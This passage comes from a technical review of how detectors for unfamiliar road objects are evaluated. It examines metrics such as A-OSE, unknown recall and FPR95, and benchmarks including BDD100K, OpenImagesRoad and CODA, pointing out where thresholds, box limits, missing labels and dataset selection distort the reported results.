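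In this example, the unknown objects are again in separate images, with 95 boxes on and around them. If a scoring method labels 60 of these boxes "unknown" and leaves 35 with a known label, at a threshold that keeps 95% of the boxes on known images, FPR95 is $35/95 = 0.37$. All 60 rejected boxes count in the method's favour, including the 45 that lie on no unknown object. If there were 100 more unknown objects on which the detector placed no box, unknown recall would halve to 0.075, but FPR95 and AUROC would not change because both depend only on the boxes the detector places.

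Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on the driving dataset BDD100K produced no box above its threshold on 59% of one set of test images and 45% of another. Earlier papers had therefore computed AUROC and FPR95 for this detector on as little as 41% of the images. After Montoya and colleagues cleaned the first set, one scoring method reached an AUROC of 97.7% on it, but methods of this kind flagged on average only about 9% of the unknown objects in the driving tests.

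The benchmark needed cleaning because Montoya and colleagues found known objects, mostly people and dining tables, in 252 images that were supposed to contain none. A correct "person" box on such an image had counted as an error. The researchers still report AUROC and FPR95 alongside the other metrics, because these two need no box annotations and can improve when a detector rejects a box on an object that annotators overlooked.

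The table shows how each number would change if the tester added one more unknown object with the given outcome to the example.

| Number | Value in the example | One more mislabelled | One more flagged | One more ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OSE | 35 | Rises | No change | No change |
| nOSE | 0.35 | Rises | Falls slightly | Falls slightly |
| WI | 0.0875 | Rises | No change | No change |
| Unknown recall | 0.15 | Falls | Rises | Falls |
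| Unknown precision | 0.25 | No change | Rises | No change |
| Unknown AP | 0.04 to 0.15 | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Class-agnostic AP | 0.55 to 0.74 | Usually rises | Usually rises | Falls |
| Super-class AP | 0.16 to 0.39 | Usually rises if the super-class is right, otherwise falls | Usually rises | Falls |
| AUROC | Depends on the scores | Usually falls | Usually rises | No change |
| FPR95 | 0.37 | Rises | Falls | No change |

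nOSE and unknown recall together give the shares of all three outcomes, which no single number in the table does. The share of ignored objects is one minus their sum, provided that no object is counted in both.

### What an average hides

Suppose the 100 unknown objects in the example belong to three groups.

| Group | Objects | Mislabelled | Flagged | Ignored | nOSE | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
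| Unusual vehicles | 30 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Animals | 40 | 10 | 8 | 22 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Debris | 30 | 1 | 5 | 24 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The overall nOSE of 0.35 is not representative of any one group. The detector finds nearly all unusual vehicles but mislabels them, and it draws no box around most of the debris. Better rejection of wrong labels alone could therefore fix most of the vehicle errors but would bring almost no improvement on debris.

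The totals also depend on the mix of objects in the test set. With the same detector and rates per group, a test set of 10 vehicles, 40 animals and 50 pieces of debris would give an nOSE of 0.20 instead of 0.35, and the share of ignored objects would rise from 0.50 to 0.63. A paper could report this change as progress or as a setback. Normalising by the number of objects makes A-OSE comparable between test sets of different sizes, as Montoya and colleagues intend, but not between test sets with different mixes of objects.

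Their own results follow the invented pattern. They sorted unknown classes into "near" ones, which resemble a known class as a zebra resembles a horse, and more distant ones. The near objects had the highest nOSE but were also flagged most often, at about 14%. The most distant objects were rarely confused with a known class, but most methods flagged only about 3% of them. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear difference between the groups.

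Rates measured on small groups need confidence intervals. The detector mislabelled 24 of 30 vehicles (95% interval 61% to 92%) and 1 of 30 pieces of debris (0% to 17%), so the two groups clearly differ in how often they are mislabelled. Unknown recall was 2 in 30 for vehicles (1% to 22%) and 5 in 30 for debris (6% to 35%), which is not enough evidence to conclude that the detector flags debris better than vehicles.

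### The threshold and the unit of counting

A-OSE, nOSE, WI, unknown recall and unknown precision all describe a detector at a single confidence threshold. Raising the threshold turns some mislabelled objects into ignored ones. Earlier work computed A-OSE from all boxes scoring at least 0.05, and WI at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects. Hosoya and colleagues plotted both metrics over the full range of thresholds for several detectors and found that the ranking of the detectors changed with the threshold.

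Published tables contain the same contradiction. Among seven detectors that Lv and colleagues compare on the first stage of a standard benchmark, RandBox has the best WI, at 0.0240, but comes fourth by A-OSE. Their own detector has the best A-OSE, at 3,648, but comes third by WI. The numerator of WI counts the same errors as A-OSE, so the disagreement probably comes largely from the different thresholds.

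Ammar and colleagues point out that a fixed score of 0.05 also means different things for different detectors. In their test on PASCAL VOC and COCO images, RandBox made 44,224 open-set errors and ORE, an older detector, made 8,279. In Lv and colleagues' table, which uses images from the same two collections, RandBox made 4,498 and ORE 10,459. The test images and settings differ, so both tables may be correct, but these A-OSE counts don't show which detector mislabels fewer objects.

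Montoya and colleagues define A-OSE as a number of objects, but Hosoya and colleagues define it as a number of predicted boxes. *Beyond Known Objects* also defines it as a number of objects, but its table gives a detector called CAT an A-OSE of 4,131 on a test set with 1,853 unknown objects. This is possible only if the code counted more than one box for some objects. In the invented test, a detector that put both a "car" and a "truck" box on each of the 35 mislabelled objects would have an A-OSE of 70 by boxes and 35 by objects. Suppression within each class would keep both boxes. Dividing the box count by 100 would then give an "nOSE" of 0.70, which would not be a share of objects.

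For a vehicle, the obvious threshold is the one it already uses. If the detector has not yet been deployed, someone has to choose a threshold and, in doing so, judge which errors matter. *Beyond Known Objects* sets the class confidence below which a box can become "unknown" by trying thresholds from 0 to 1 on images separate from the test set. For each threshold, it divides accuracy on known classes and unknown recall by their respective maximums and adds the two ratios. It uses the threshold with the highest sum, 0.25. This method treats a 10% loss of accuracy on pedestrians and cars as equal to a 10% loss of unknown recall, which few safety engineers would accept without justification.

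### The limit on boxes per image

False "unknown" boxes do not lower unknown recall. Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector could find almost every unknown object by covering the image with a dense grid of "unknown" boxes. Suppose the detector in the invented test outputs 2,060 "unknown" boxes instead of 60 and flags 40 objects instead of 15. Unknown recall rises from 0.15 to 0.40, while unknown precision falls from 0.25 to 0.02. A paper that reports only recall and A-OSE would show a large improvement but not the fall in precision.

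Several papers from 2026 therefore limit the number of boxes to 100 per image. Lv and colleagues reran an earlier method, CROWD, with this limit before comparing it with their own method. Zhang and colleagues left CROWD out of their comparison because its public code keeps up to 10,000 boxes per image. Zhang and colleagues count boxes of all labels toward the 100, while Lv and colleagues describe their limit in one place as applying to all boxes and in another as applying only to "unknown" boxes.

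Two detectors limited to 100 boxes each may still label different numbers of them "unknown", say 5 and 60, and the one with more can find more unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues checked how much of their own lead came from this. They treated 20 COCO classes as known and the other 60 as unknown. Their detector flagged 42.5% of the unknown objects and RandBox 10.5%, but RandBox output an average of only 5.1 "unknown" boxes per image. When Zhang and colleagues kept only that many of their own highest-scoring "unknown" boxes, their recall fell to 12.2%. OrthogonalDet flagged 14.4% with 12.1 "unknown" boxes per image, and their detector flagged 20.7% with the same number. Their detector still finds more objects at equal box counts, but most of its gain over RandBox came from using more boxes.

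A hundred boxes is also far more than a road scene needs. The test images of *Beyond Known Objects* average fewer than eight labelled objects each. In a later stage of Zhang and colleagues' test, OrthogonalDet output 53 "unknown" boxes per image but flagged only 23% of the unknown objects. A planner could not treat all 53 as obstacles, so recall at the 100-box limit is weak evidence of how many objects a vehicle could react to.

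### Missing labels

A tester can only match a box to a labelled object. If 15 of the 45 false "unknown" boxes in the invented test lie on real traffic cones and bins that the annotators missed, labelling those objects makes 30 of the 60 boxes correct. Unknown precision doubles from 0.25 to 0.50 and unknown recall rises from 15/100 to 30/115, or 0.26, although the detector's output has not changed.

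Zhang and colleagues say this is why papers on open-world detection report unknown recall rather than unknown AP. Recall doesn't count unmatched boxes, so a missing label cannot turn a good box into an error. But recall does depend on which objects the annotators labelled, and the relabelling of COCO-Mixed shows how much. *Beyond Known Objects* scored the same detectors on the old labels and on its relabelled version, COCO-Open, which a second annotator had checked. The table gives unknown recall, averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds, and A-OSE, which here is a count of boxes. The last two columns divide A-OSE by the number of labelled unknown objects, which is 433 with the old labels and 1,853 with the new.

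| Detector | Recall, old labels | Recall, new labels | A-OSE, old | A-OSE, new | A-OSE per unknown object, old | A-OSE per unknown object, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% | 1,296 | 3,755 | 2.99 | 2.03 |
| CAT | 15.9% | 9.6% | 1,343 | 4,131 | 3.10 | 2.23 |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% | 770 | 1,855 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| HYP-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% | 326 | 881 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| NAN-SPOT (the paper's own) | 48.1% | 39.2% | 104 | 308 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

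With the new labels, every detector flags a smaller share of the unknown objects. A-OSE roughly triples, but the number of wrong known boxes per unknown object falls for all five. The drops in both measures could be explained if the first annotators had labelled the more conspicuous objects, because detectors tend to put a box on such objects, right or wrong, and miss the rest. The old labels would then have made the detectors look better at finding unknown objects than they were. NAN-SPOT also replaces HYP-OW as the detector with the best recall, but the margins are only a point or two, and a few images could reverse them.

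The relabelled set is small and consists of everyday photographs, so the size of the effect may differ on road scenes. The same paper tested on LVIS, a much larger set of labels for COCO images, where the best unknown recall was only 18.1%. It attributes this to incomplete labels, because correct boxes on unlabelled objects count as false detections. But missing labels explain low precision better than low recall, since they can reduce recall only when boxes on unlabelled objects take up some of the 100 places. LVIS also names many more kinds of object, and some of the drop may be because these are harder to find.

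A tester who cannot relabel a whole test set can still correct unknown precision by checking a random sample of the unmatched "unknown" boxes by eye. This doesn't correct recall, because the sample contains no objects that both the annotators and the detector missed.

### The numbers to report

An evaluator can cover all three outcomes with a short list, all of it taken at the vehicle's operating threshold and with objects, not boxes, as the unit:

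- for each group of unknown objects, the number labelled and how many of them the detector mislabelled, flagged and ignored, with a note of how many had both labels
- the number of "unknown" boxes per image and the share that matched an unknown object, with the result of the check by eye
- the number of known objects, how many the detector found, how many it flagged as "unknown", and the number of false known boxes
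- the operating threshold, the limit on boxes per image and the IoU bar

The third item is needed because a detector can improve all its results on unknown objects by labelling pedestrians it is unsure about as "unknown". Hosoya and colleagues note that A-OSE and WI do not count this error. Readers can compute A-OSE, nOSE, WI, unknown recall and unknown precision from the listed figures. Unknown AP is worth adding when the unknown objects are fully labelled. AUROC and FPR95 are worth adding when the method only rescores existing boxes, but they must be reported with the share of unknown objects that have no box.

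## Tests with held-out classes and borrowed images

Researchers can create unknown classes by leaving them out of the training data, or by training a detector on one image collection and taking the unknown objects from another. Neither approach needs much new annotation, and the researchers know which classes the detector never learned. Detectors flagged about 3% of the unknown objects in one published test and about 85% in another, and much of this gap comes from how the researchers built and scored the tests.

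### A driving detector on everyday photographs

In 2025 Montoya and colleagues took detectors trained on BDD100K, a set of American driving images with ten classes such as car, pedestrian and traffic light, and ran them on photographs from COCO and OpenImages. Before the image sets were cleaned, Faster R-CNN drew no box in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of those from COCO. A version also trained on artificial outliers, a method called VOS, still drew no box in 54% and 40% of them. The boxes a detector does draw can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the detector misses the camels and falsely reports a car.

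Most of the 252 faulty images that the researchers removed matter little for a driving detector, because 142 of them showed a dining table, which is a class in PASCAL VOC but not in BDD100K. For the BDD100K detectors, the researchers removed only the photographs with people, since "pedestrian" is a known class. This left 1,873 photographs from COCO and 1,695 from OpenImages.

The operating threshold maximizes average precision on the known classes, so the results are for a detector tuned for ordinary use. A scoring method then relabels some of the remaining boxes as "unknown", with its own threshold set so that 95% of the boxes on known objects keep their label. The table gives the shares of unknown objects on the COCO photographs for two scoring methods. MSP uses the highest softmax score of each box, and LaRD compares features from an inner layer of the network with those of the training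 objects.

| Detector trained on BDD100K | Mislabelled with MSP | Flagged with MSP | Mislabelled with LaRD | Flagged with LaRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| RT-DETR | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.8% | 24.4% |

With either method, the first three detectors mislabel or flag a combined 5% to 7% of the unknown objects and draw no box on about 94%. The better method flags some objects that the other mislabels, but it doesn't detect any more objects. Results on the OpenImages photographs are similar, with these three detectors drawing boxes on 4% to 7% of the objects.

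RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, finds more unknown objects but still misses most of them. With this detector, LaRD reaches an AUROC of 99.4% on the OpenImages photographs and leaves no unknown object with a known label, but RT-DETR draws boxes around only 15% of the unknown objects.

### Similar objects get a wrong name, dissimilar ones get no box

For detectors trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, Montoya and colleagues sorted the test photographs by hand into "near" and "far" sets. Besides zebras, the near set includes foxes and bears, because they resemble dogs, and beds, because they resemble couches. The photographs for the BDD100K detectors form a third set, "farther". They are less similar to the BDD100K images than the near and far sets are to the PASCAL VOC images, as measured with CLIP, an image-comparison model.

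With Faster R-CNN and a scoring method called GEN, which flags boxes whose class scores are spread over several classes, the COCO results are:

- near: 14% mislabelled, 26% flagged, 60% ignored
- far: 9% mislabelled, 11% flagged, 80% ignored
- farther: 2% mislabelled, 3% flagged, 95% ignored

An object that resembles a known class is therefore more likely to be both mislabelled and flagged, because either outcome requires the detector to draw a box around it. The scoring method then determines which outcome occurs. With a weaker scoring method, based on the Mahalanobis distance to the known classes, the same detector mislabelled 45% of the near objects and flagged almost none. Most dissimilar objects get no box, so they are never scored. The flagged shares given earlier, about 14% for near objects and 3% to 9% for farther ones, are averages over all the detectors.

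In image classification, by contrast, unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones are the harder case. Montoya and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a detector has to localise objects, and resemblance helps it find them. The "unknown" boxes also become less reliable as the unfamiliar classes become less like the known ones. With GEN, 74% of the boxes matched a labelled unknown object in the near COCO set but only 23% in the farther one, although some of the unmatched boxes probably lie on real objects without labels.

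The pattern suggests that on a road, a detector would call an unusual lorry a truck and draw no box around a mattress. The evidence is indirect, and it is stronger for the step from near to far, which uses one detector and changes only the photographs. The step to "farther" also changes the detector, its training images and its class list, and the BDD100K version of Faster R-CNN is weaker even on its own classes (31% average precision against 49%). The near set is also more varied than the zebra example suggests. It counts clothing as near to "person", and spoons, carrots and apples as near to "dining table", which they appear with but don't look like.

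RT-DETR doesn't follow the trend on the COCO photographs. The version trained on PASCAL VOC put a box on about 7% of the far objects, but the version trained on BDD100K put one on about 25% of the farther objects. This is probably because RT-DETR had been pretrained on COCO, where the supposedly unknown classes have labels. PASCAL VOC photographs contain many unlabeled objects of these classes, so further training on them would have taught the detector to treat such objects as background. Street scenes contain far fewer of them, so the detector may have kept more of what it learned from COCO. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

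Pretraining also affects the averages, since the 9% for farther objects includes RT-DETR, which flagged up to 25% of them. The other BDD100K detectors flagged at most about 6%, which is the better estimate for a detector trained without labels for these objects.

### When the class and the setting change together

COCO and OpenImages are general photo collections, and most of their pictures are not road scenes. BDD100K contains only street scenes filmed through a windscreen. If a detector trained on it misses a camel in a holiday photograph, the cause could be the unfamiliar animal or the unfamiliar kind of picture, and the test can't show which.

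One control would be to run the same detector on COCO photographs of cars and buses. If it detected a much smaller share of them than it does in BDD100K, the setting would explain part of the 95% ignored share. The benchmark cannot include this control because it requires photographs without any known class.

An unfamiliar setting may lower the scores of every box, which would exaggerate how many unknown objects the detector ignores on the road. The test could also understate that number, because photographers often place their subject large and in the centre, which makes it easier to detect than a deer 80 metres ahead at dusk. The test shows that the detectors have no general ability to find objects of any kind, but it does not measure how many deer they would miss.

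### Finding the object and naming it wrongly

OpenImagesRoad, the benchmark by Ammar and colleagues, uses unknown objects that are more closely related to traffic. It contains every OpenImages picture with at least one vehicle or street sign and no indoor object, a total of 228,153 pictures with about 1.1 million labelled objects. The researchers divided the classes within each super-class by frequency. Classes in the more common half with at least 60 examples became known and the rest became unknown, which gave 50 known and 113 unknown classes. Pictures with unknown objects appear only in the validation and test sets, so the test belongs to the unseen scenario to the extent that the annotations are complete.

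Splitting classes by frequency is a sensible way to imitate practice, because driving datasets tend to leave out rare classes. The class list published by CEA, the French research organisation that hosts the benchmark, includes many unknown classes that matter on a road, such as wheelchairs, Segways, golf carts, ambulances and deer. It also includes submarines, whales and space shuttles. The rule for selecting pictures doesn't require a road or a driver's viewpoint, so the benchmark tests detectors on outdoor photographs containing vehicles or signs rather than on driving images. Some unknown classes, such as ambulance and limousine, are variants of a known class. The nuScenes split described earlier sets such variants aside.

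The main result is a contrast between two detectors, OpenDet and OW-DETR++. OpenDet separates known from unknown objects by how densely the known classes fill its feature space. OW-DETR++, the researchers' own detector, trains on automatically generated boxes around likely objects that have no labels. The table adds super-class AP and unknown recall to the two scores already given for the pictures that contain only unknown objects.

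| Detector | Unknown AP | Class-agnostic AP | Super-class AP | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 45.4 | 32.5 | 11.7 | 82.3% |
| OW-DETR++ | 9.0 | 56.4 | 37.9 | 84.7% |

OW-DETR++ is better at placing boxes on unknown objects and worse at labeling them unknown. An ambulance, for example, might get a well-placed, confident "minivan" box and a much less confident "unknown" box. The first box raises class-agnostic AP and super-class AP, but unknown AP counts only the second, which ranks below many false "unknown" boxes.

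The nearly equal recall of the two detectors is less informative than it looks. Olsson and Johansson (2024), in *Exploring Open World Object Detection on Autonomous Driving Image Data*, explain that detectors descended from DETR, including OW-DETR++, always output a fixed number of boxes, commonly 100. Testers compute unknown recall from all of them, with no confidence threshold. The 84.7% is therefore the share of objects that had an "unknown" box somewhere in the output. A vehicle that discards low-confidence boxes might keep only the "minivan" box.

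As with the street sweeper and the tram, the seriousness of this error depends on which wrong class the detector assigns. Olsson and Johansson give a dangerous example. When electric scooters first appeared on the roads, detectors often classified them as pedestrians, although some scooters reach 45 km/h. The detector would locate the scooter correctly, but any prediction of its motion based on walking speed would be wrong.

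The contrast also shrinks when known objects are present. On the full test set, which mixes pictures with known and unknown objects, OpenDet's unknown AP falls from 45.4 to 9.3 and that of OW-DETR++ from 9.0 to 3.1, probably because the detectors label some known objects "unknown", which counts as a false detection. The class-agnostic AP of the two detectors is almost the same on this set (48.6 and 49.4). A street normally contains many known objects, so the results on the full set are closer to what a vehicle would get. Neither detector is strong on the 50 known classes, with an average precision of about 20 even in pictures without unknown objects.

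### Classes held out within driving datasets

If the known and unknown objects both come from driving images, the setting stays the same. *SalienDet* runs two tests of this kind. In KITTI, the known classes are car and truck, and the unknown ones are van, tram, cyclist, pedestrian, seated person and a miscellaneous class. In nuImages, only car and pedestrian are known. In a third test, the detector trains on pedestrians and buses in nuImages and looks for trucks, bikes, cars and motorcycles in BDD100K.

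These tests measure only localisation, because the detector draws boxes without class names. Recall is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, with up to 100 boxes per image. The method adds a saliency map to the image, which highlights areas that stand out visually. It is compared with OLN, a detector designed to find objects without classifying them.

| Test | Recall of OLN | Recall of *SalienDet* |
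|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 14.4% | 32.4% |
| nuImages | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| nuImages to BDD100K | 2.3% | 27.9% |

The paper attributes OLN's poor results to the short list of training classes. OLN's developers had trained it on 20 classes, whose greater variety makes it easier to learn what objects have in common. A detector trained only on cars and pedestrians is unlikely to put a box on a traffic cone. If this is right, driving detectors probably have the same problem, since their class lists are usually shorter than 20.

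The large advantage of *SalienDet* is less certain. Its saliency maps cover only the regions that a small helper network proposes, and this network was trained on 500 images with the unknown classes labelled. The detector therefore has information about the "unknown" objects that a real detector would lack. When the researchers removed the saliency maps, recall on nuImages dropped from 31.0% to 4.9%. They present this as evidence for the maps, but removing the maps also removes what the helper network learned from the labels. The 4.9% is probably the more realistic figure for a detector trained on two classes.

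The mix of unknown objects also limits the tests. In the nuImages validation set, barriers and traffic cones make up about two-thirds of the unknown objects, while debris and pushable objects together make up about 2% and hardly affect the average. In the BDD100K test, about 95% of the unknown objects are cars. The result is not useful to developers because it mostly measures whether a detector trained to detect pedestrians and buses can find a car.

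In the BDD100K test, *SalienDet* found 60% of the objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels but only 8% of those smaller than 32 by 32. Objects usually appear small because they are far away, so these results are more useful than an average over all sizes, which doesn't show how late a vehicle would detect an object.

In a separate experiment, *SalienDet* counts mislabelled objects. It uses its boxes to add "unknown" labels to the training images and then trains an ordinary detector on them. On KITTI, with car and truck as the known classes, this detector's A-OSE was 907, compared with 1,030 for a Faster R-CNN fine-tuned on the same 500 images. The KITTI validation set holds 2,081 objects of the held-out classes, so if A-OSE counts objects and not boxes, the two detectors mislabelled at least 44% and 49% of them, respectively. These rates are far above the few per cent for the BDD100K detectors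 on borrowed photographs. The difference may be partly because vans resemble cars and stand in the same streets, but different thresholds could also explain much of it.

In their master's thesis, Olsson and Johansson trained PROB, a newer type of detector that estimates objectness separately from class, on the Zenseact Open Dataset. This driving dataset labels 14 classes of moving object, including strollers, wheelchairs, trailers and small personal transporters. The classes became known in four stages, and those not yet known at each stage served as unknown objects. PROB did worse than on COCO in every measure at every stage, except for wilderness impact in the first. Neither wilderness impact nor A-OSE is comparable between datasets, so the evidence on unknown objects comes mainly from unknown recall.

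The researchers lacked the computing power to use the whole dataset, so they used only daytime images in clear or partly clear conditions. Bad weather therefore cannot explain the drop, and night and rain remain untested. They attribute the drop to the dataset's difficulty, and one visible difference is its large share of small objects. They also found the same kind of vehicle annotated as a single truck in one image and as a truck with a trailer in another. While "trailer" is still an unknown class, a correct box around the whole vehicle would count as an error in the second image. ORE, the first open-world detector, had also performed poorly in an earlier test on driving images from the United States and India. The researchers who ran that test attributed the result partly to how much objects of one class vary in size on a road.

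Olsson and Johansson then changed the training, with mixed results. Starting with large, easy objects and adding small ones later improved detection of the known classes, but it had little effect on detection of the unknown ones or made it worse. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector that gets better at finding known classes also gets better at finding unknown ones. Cropping the training images around rare classes reduced A-OSE at every stage.

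### The shares side by side

The table below gives the percentage of unknown objects with each outcome. "Any box" is the share the detector localised, whatever the label. A blank cell means the study did not report the figure. For Montoya and colleagues, the ignored share is 100% minus the mislabelled and flagged shares. The Faster R-CNN rows use GEN scoring and the RT-DETR rows use LaRD.

The shares of unknown objects flagged cannot be ranked across studies. Montoya and colleagues discard every box that scores below a threshold tuned for the known classes, while the recall of OW-DETR++ includes its lowest-scoring boxes. The OpenImagesRoad detectors were trained on 50 classes, and the others on 20 or fewer. The *SalienDet* rows require boxes to fit more tightly on average than the rest, which lowers their shares.

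| Test images | Detector (known classes) | Any box | Mislabelled | Flagged | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | Faster R-CNN (PASCAL VOC) | 40 | 14 | 26 | 60 |
| COCO, far | Faster R-CNN (PASCAL VOC) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 80 |
| COCO, farther | Faster R-CNN (BDD100K) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 95 |
| COCO, farther | RT-DETR (BDD100K) | 25 | 1 | 24 | 75 |
| OpenImages, near | Faster R-CNN (PASCAL VOC) | 33 | 16 | 17 | 67 |
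| OpenImages, far | Faster R-CNN (PASCAL VOC) | 12 | 5 | 7 | 88 |
| OpenImages, farther | Faster R-CNN (BDD100K) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 96 |
| OpenImages, farther | RT-DETR (BDD100K) | 15 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| OpenImagesRoad, unknown objects only | OpenDet (50 classes) | | | 82 | |
| OpenImagesRoad, unknown objects only | OW-DETR++ (50 classes) | | | 85 | |
| KITTI | *SalienDet* (car, truck) | 32 | | | |
| nuImages | *SalienDet* (car, pedestrian) | 31 | | | |
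| BDD100K | *SalienDet* (pedestrian, bus) | 28 | | | |

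## Tests on rare objects recorded on real roads

Datasets of corner cases avoid the main weakness of borrowed photographs because vehicles recorded the objects in ordinary traffic. A corner case here is a rare object or situation that could endanger the vehicle or others and that detectors handle badly. CODA is the main dataset that puts boxes around such objects, and most claims about how detectors perform on rare road objects trace back to it.

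### What CODA contains

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 camera images from three driving datasets: KITTI from Germany, nuScenes (scenes from Singapore), and ONCE, which has a million images from Chinese cities. The researchers drew boxes around 5,937 objects in 34 classes, about four per image. About 75% of the images show clear weather, and 9% show night scenes.

An object had to meet two criteria:

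- Risk: it blocks, or is about to block, a path the vehicle could take. Trees and buildings beside the road do not count.
- Novelty: it belongs to none of the common classes of driving datasets, or it is an unusual example of one. Li and colleagues took the common classes from SODA10M, another driving dataset: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle.

More than 90% of the objects in CODA belong to novel classes, and the rest are unusual examples of common ones. Some are dogs and pushchairs, but most are traffic facilities such as cones and barriers. Cones and barriers are known classes in the official nuScenes detection task, so many of the objects in CODA are not novel to a detector trained on that task. For reasons like this, *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines corner cases relative to the training data. A cone is a corner case for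 a detector trained on SODA10M but not for one trained on nuScenes.

### From a million images to 1,057

KITTI and nuScenes already had labels for uncommon objects, so the researchers could pick images by hand. ONCE was too large for that, and they first reduced it with an automatic pipeline:

1. Remove the ground from each laser scan and group the remaining points into clusters. Two neighbouring points go into the same cluster unless the line between them runs nearly parallel to the laser beam, which usually means that one object stands behind another.
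2. Project each cluster onto the camera image and draw a box around it. Drop clusters that are very small or very far away.
3. Label every pixel with a segmentation network and drop boxes that mostly cover road, pavement, buildings, vegetation or other background.
4. Run a strong detector, trained on a private dataset of millions of images, and drop every box that overlaps one of its detections of a common class.
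5. Have people check the images that still contain a box, about 10% of the total. They discard images without a corner case, correct the boxes and add missing ones. Two other annotators then verify each annotator's work.

This left 1,057 ONCE images with 4,413 objects. With its default settings, the pipeline draws only 1,522 boxes in these images, so annotators must have drawn the boxes for at least 65% of the objects. The automatic filters therefore mainly selected the images, and the annotators chose which objects in them to box.

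### What the detectors found

Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on SODA10M, BDD100K or the Waymo driving dataset, without further training on CODA. They report recall averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. They did not use precision because the boxes cover only the most difficult objects in each image.

The table shows six of the detectors. "All objects" counts any box on an object, regardless of class name. "Common" and "novel" are the two groups of classes. All figures are percentages, averaged over IoU thresholds with no 10-box limit except in two columns.

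| Detector | Training data | Recall on its own test set | All objects | All objects, IoU 0.5 | All objects, at most 10 boxes per image | Common | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 28.7 | |
| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 23.9 | |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 | 4.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
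| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 40.7 | 10.7 | 19.2 | 4.3 | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 19.6 | 4.7 | 29.5 | 7.6 |

Papers often quote the best result for all objects, 12.8%, as the share of corner cases that detectors find. This strict average understates what they find at the usual IoU of 0.5, where the best detector reached 25.2%. But it overstates what they find with fewer boxes. RetinaNet produced 86 boxes per image on average to reach that result, and when only the ten highest-scoring boxes were kept, no detector found more than 5.7%. A vehicle's operating threshold would also remove most low-scoring boxes, though the paper does not report results at such a threshold.

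Many of these boxes must also carry a wrong label, because the RetinaNet trained on SODA10M can output only the six common classes. Fewer than 10% of CODA's objects belong to those classes. Even if the detector found all of them, at least 17% of the novel objects must have had a box with a common-class label, such as car or pedestrian, for it to find 25.2% of all objects at this very low threshold. The remaining three-quarters had no well-fitting box.

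The recall on novel classes needs the most careful interpretation. ORE is the only detector in the table with an "unknown" label, so only its 3.4% (7.6% at an IoU of 0.5) measures how well a detector flags unknown objects. For the BDD100K detectors, the researchers counted every prediction other than pedestrian, rider, car, truck and train as novel, including classes labelled in training, such as traffic signs and bicycles. RetinaNet's 9.7% therefore mixes correct detections of trained classes with boxes such as "traffic sign" on a cone, and does not measure whether it can recognise an object as unfamiliar. The Waymo detectors have a single "vehicle" class, which the researchers counted as both common and novel, so a "vehicle" box around a skip would have counted as a success.

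Even ORE's 3.4% is probably too high. ORE separates known from unknown objects with two score distributions, fitted on labelled examples of both. The main text describes fitting them on SODA10M's validation images, but according to the appendix the researchers also used all of CODA, the test set. The fitting data therefore included the objects that were supposed to be new to ORE in the test.

The RetinaNet trained on BDD100K found 21.0% of the large objects, but only 8.3% of the medium ones and 4.1% of the small ones. Li and colleagues don't report recall by class, so it's unclear whether detectors missed the dogs as often as the cones.

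### How the selection shaped the test

CODA's pipeline looks for images in which the laser scanner found an object that a strong detector did not report as a common class, so it selects images that are hard for detectors. The same RetinaNet reached a recall of only 10.2% on the ONCE images, against 12.8% on the whole dataset. Given the number of objects in each part, its recall on the KITTI and nuScenes images must have been about 20%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the pipeline, which they did not use on those two datasets. Some of it could also come from differences in country and camera, and from the very different objects in the three parts.

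The selection also probably leaves CODA with too few unknown objects that detectors mislabel and too many that they ignore. Step 4 removes any box that overlaps a detected car or truck with an IoU above 0.25, even if the detection is wrong. If the detector labels a street sweeper as a truck, this step removes the sweeper from the candidates. Annotators could restore it only if something else in the image survived the filters.

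Step 3 has a similar weakness. *SDAC* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which a segmentation network of the same design as CODA's, trained without buses, labelled an overturned white bus as a building. If CODA's network made such a mistake, the object would be dropped from the candidate list before anyone saw it.

The pipeline misses many rare objects even without these errors. Li and colleagues ran it as a detector on the KITTI part of CODA, which they had chosen without it:

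| Method | Medium objects, IoU 0.5 | Large objects, IoU 0.5 | Medium objects, IoU 0.3 | Large objects, IoU 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| CODA's pipeline | 23.8% | 44.9% | 39.6% | 63.9% |

The pipeline found far more objects than Faster R-CNN, but it had the advantage of a laser scanner and still missed over half of the large objects at the usual IoU threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 more than tripled Faster R-CNN's recall on large objects. Loose boxes are therefore common on rare road objects, so recall is worth measuring at a lower IoU as well in these tests.

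### Open-set detectors on CODA images

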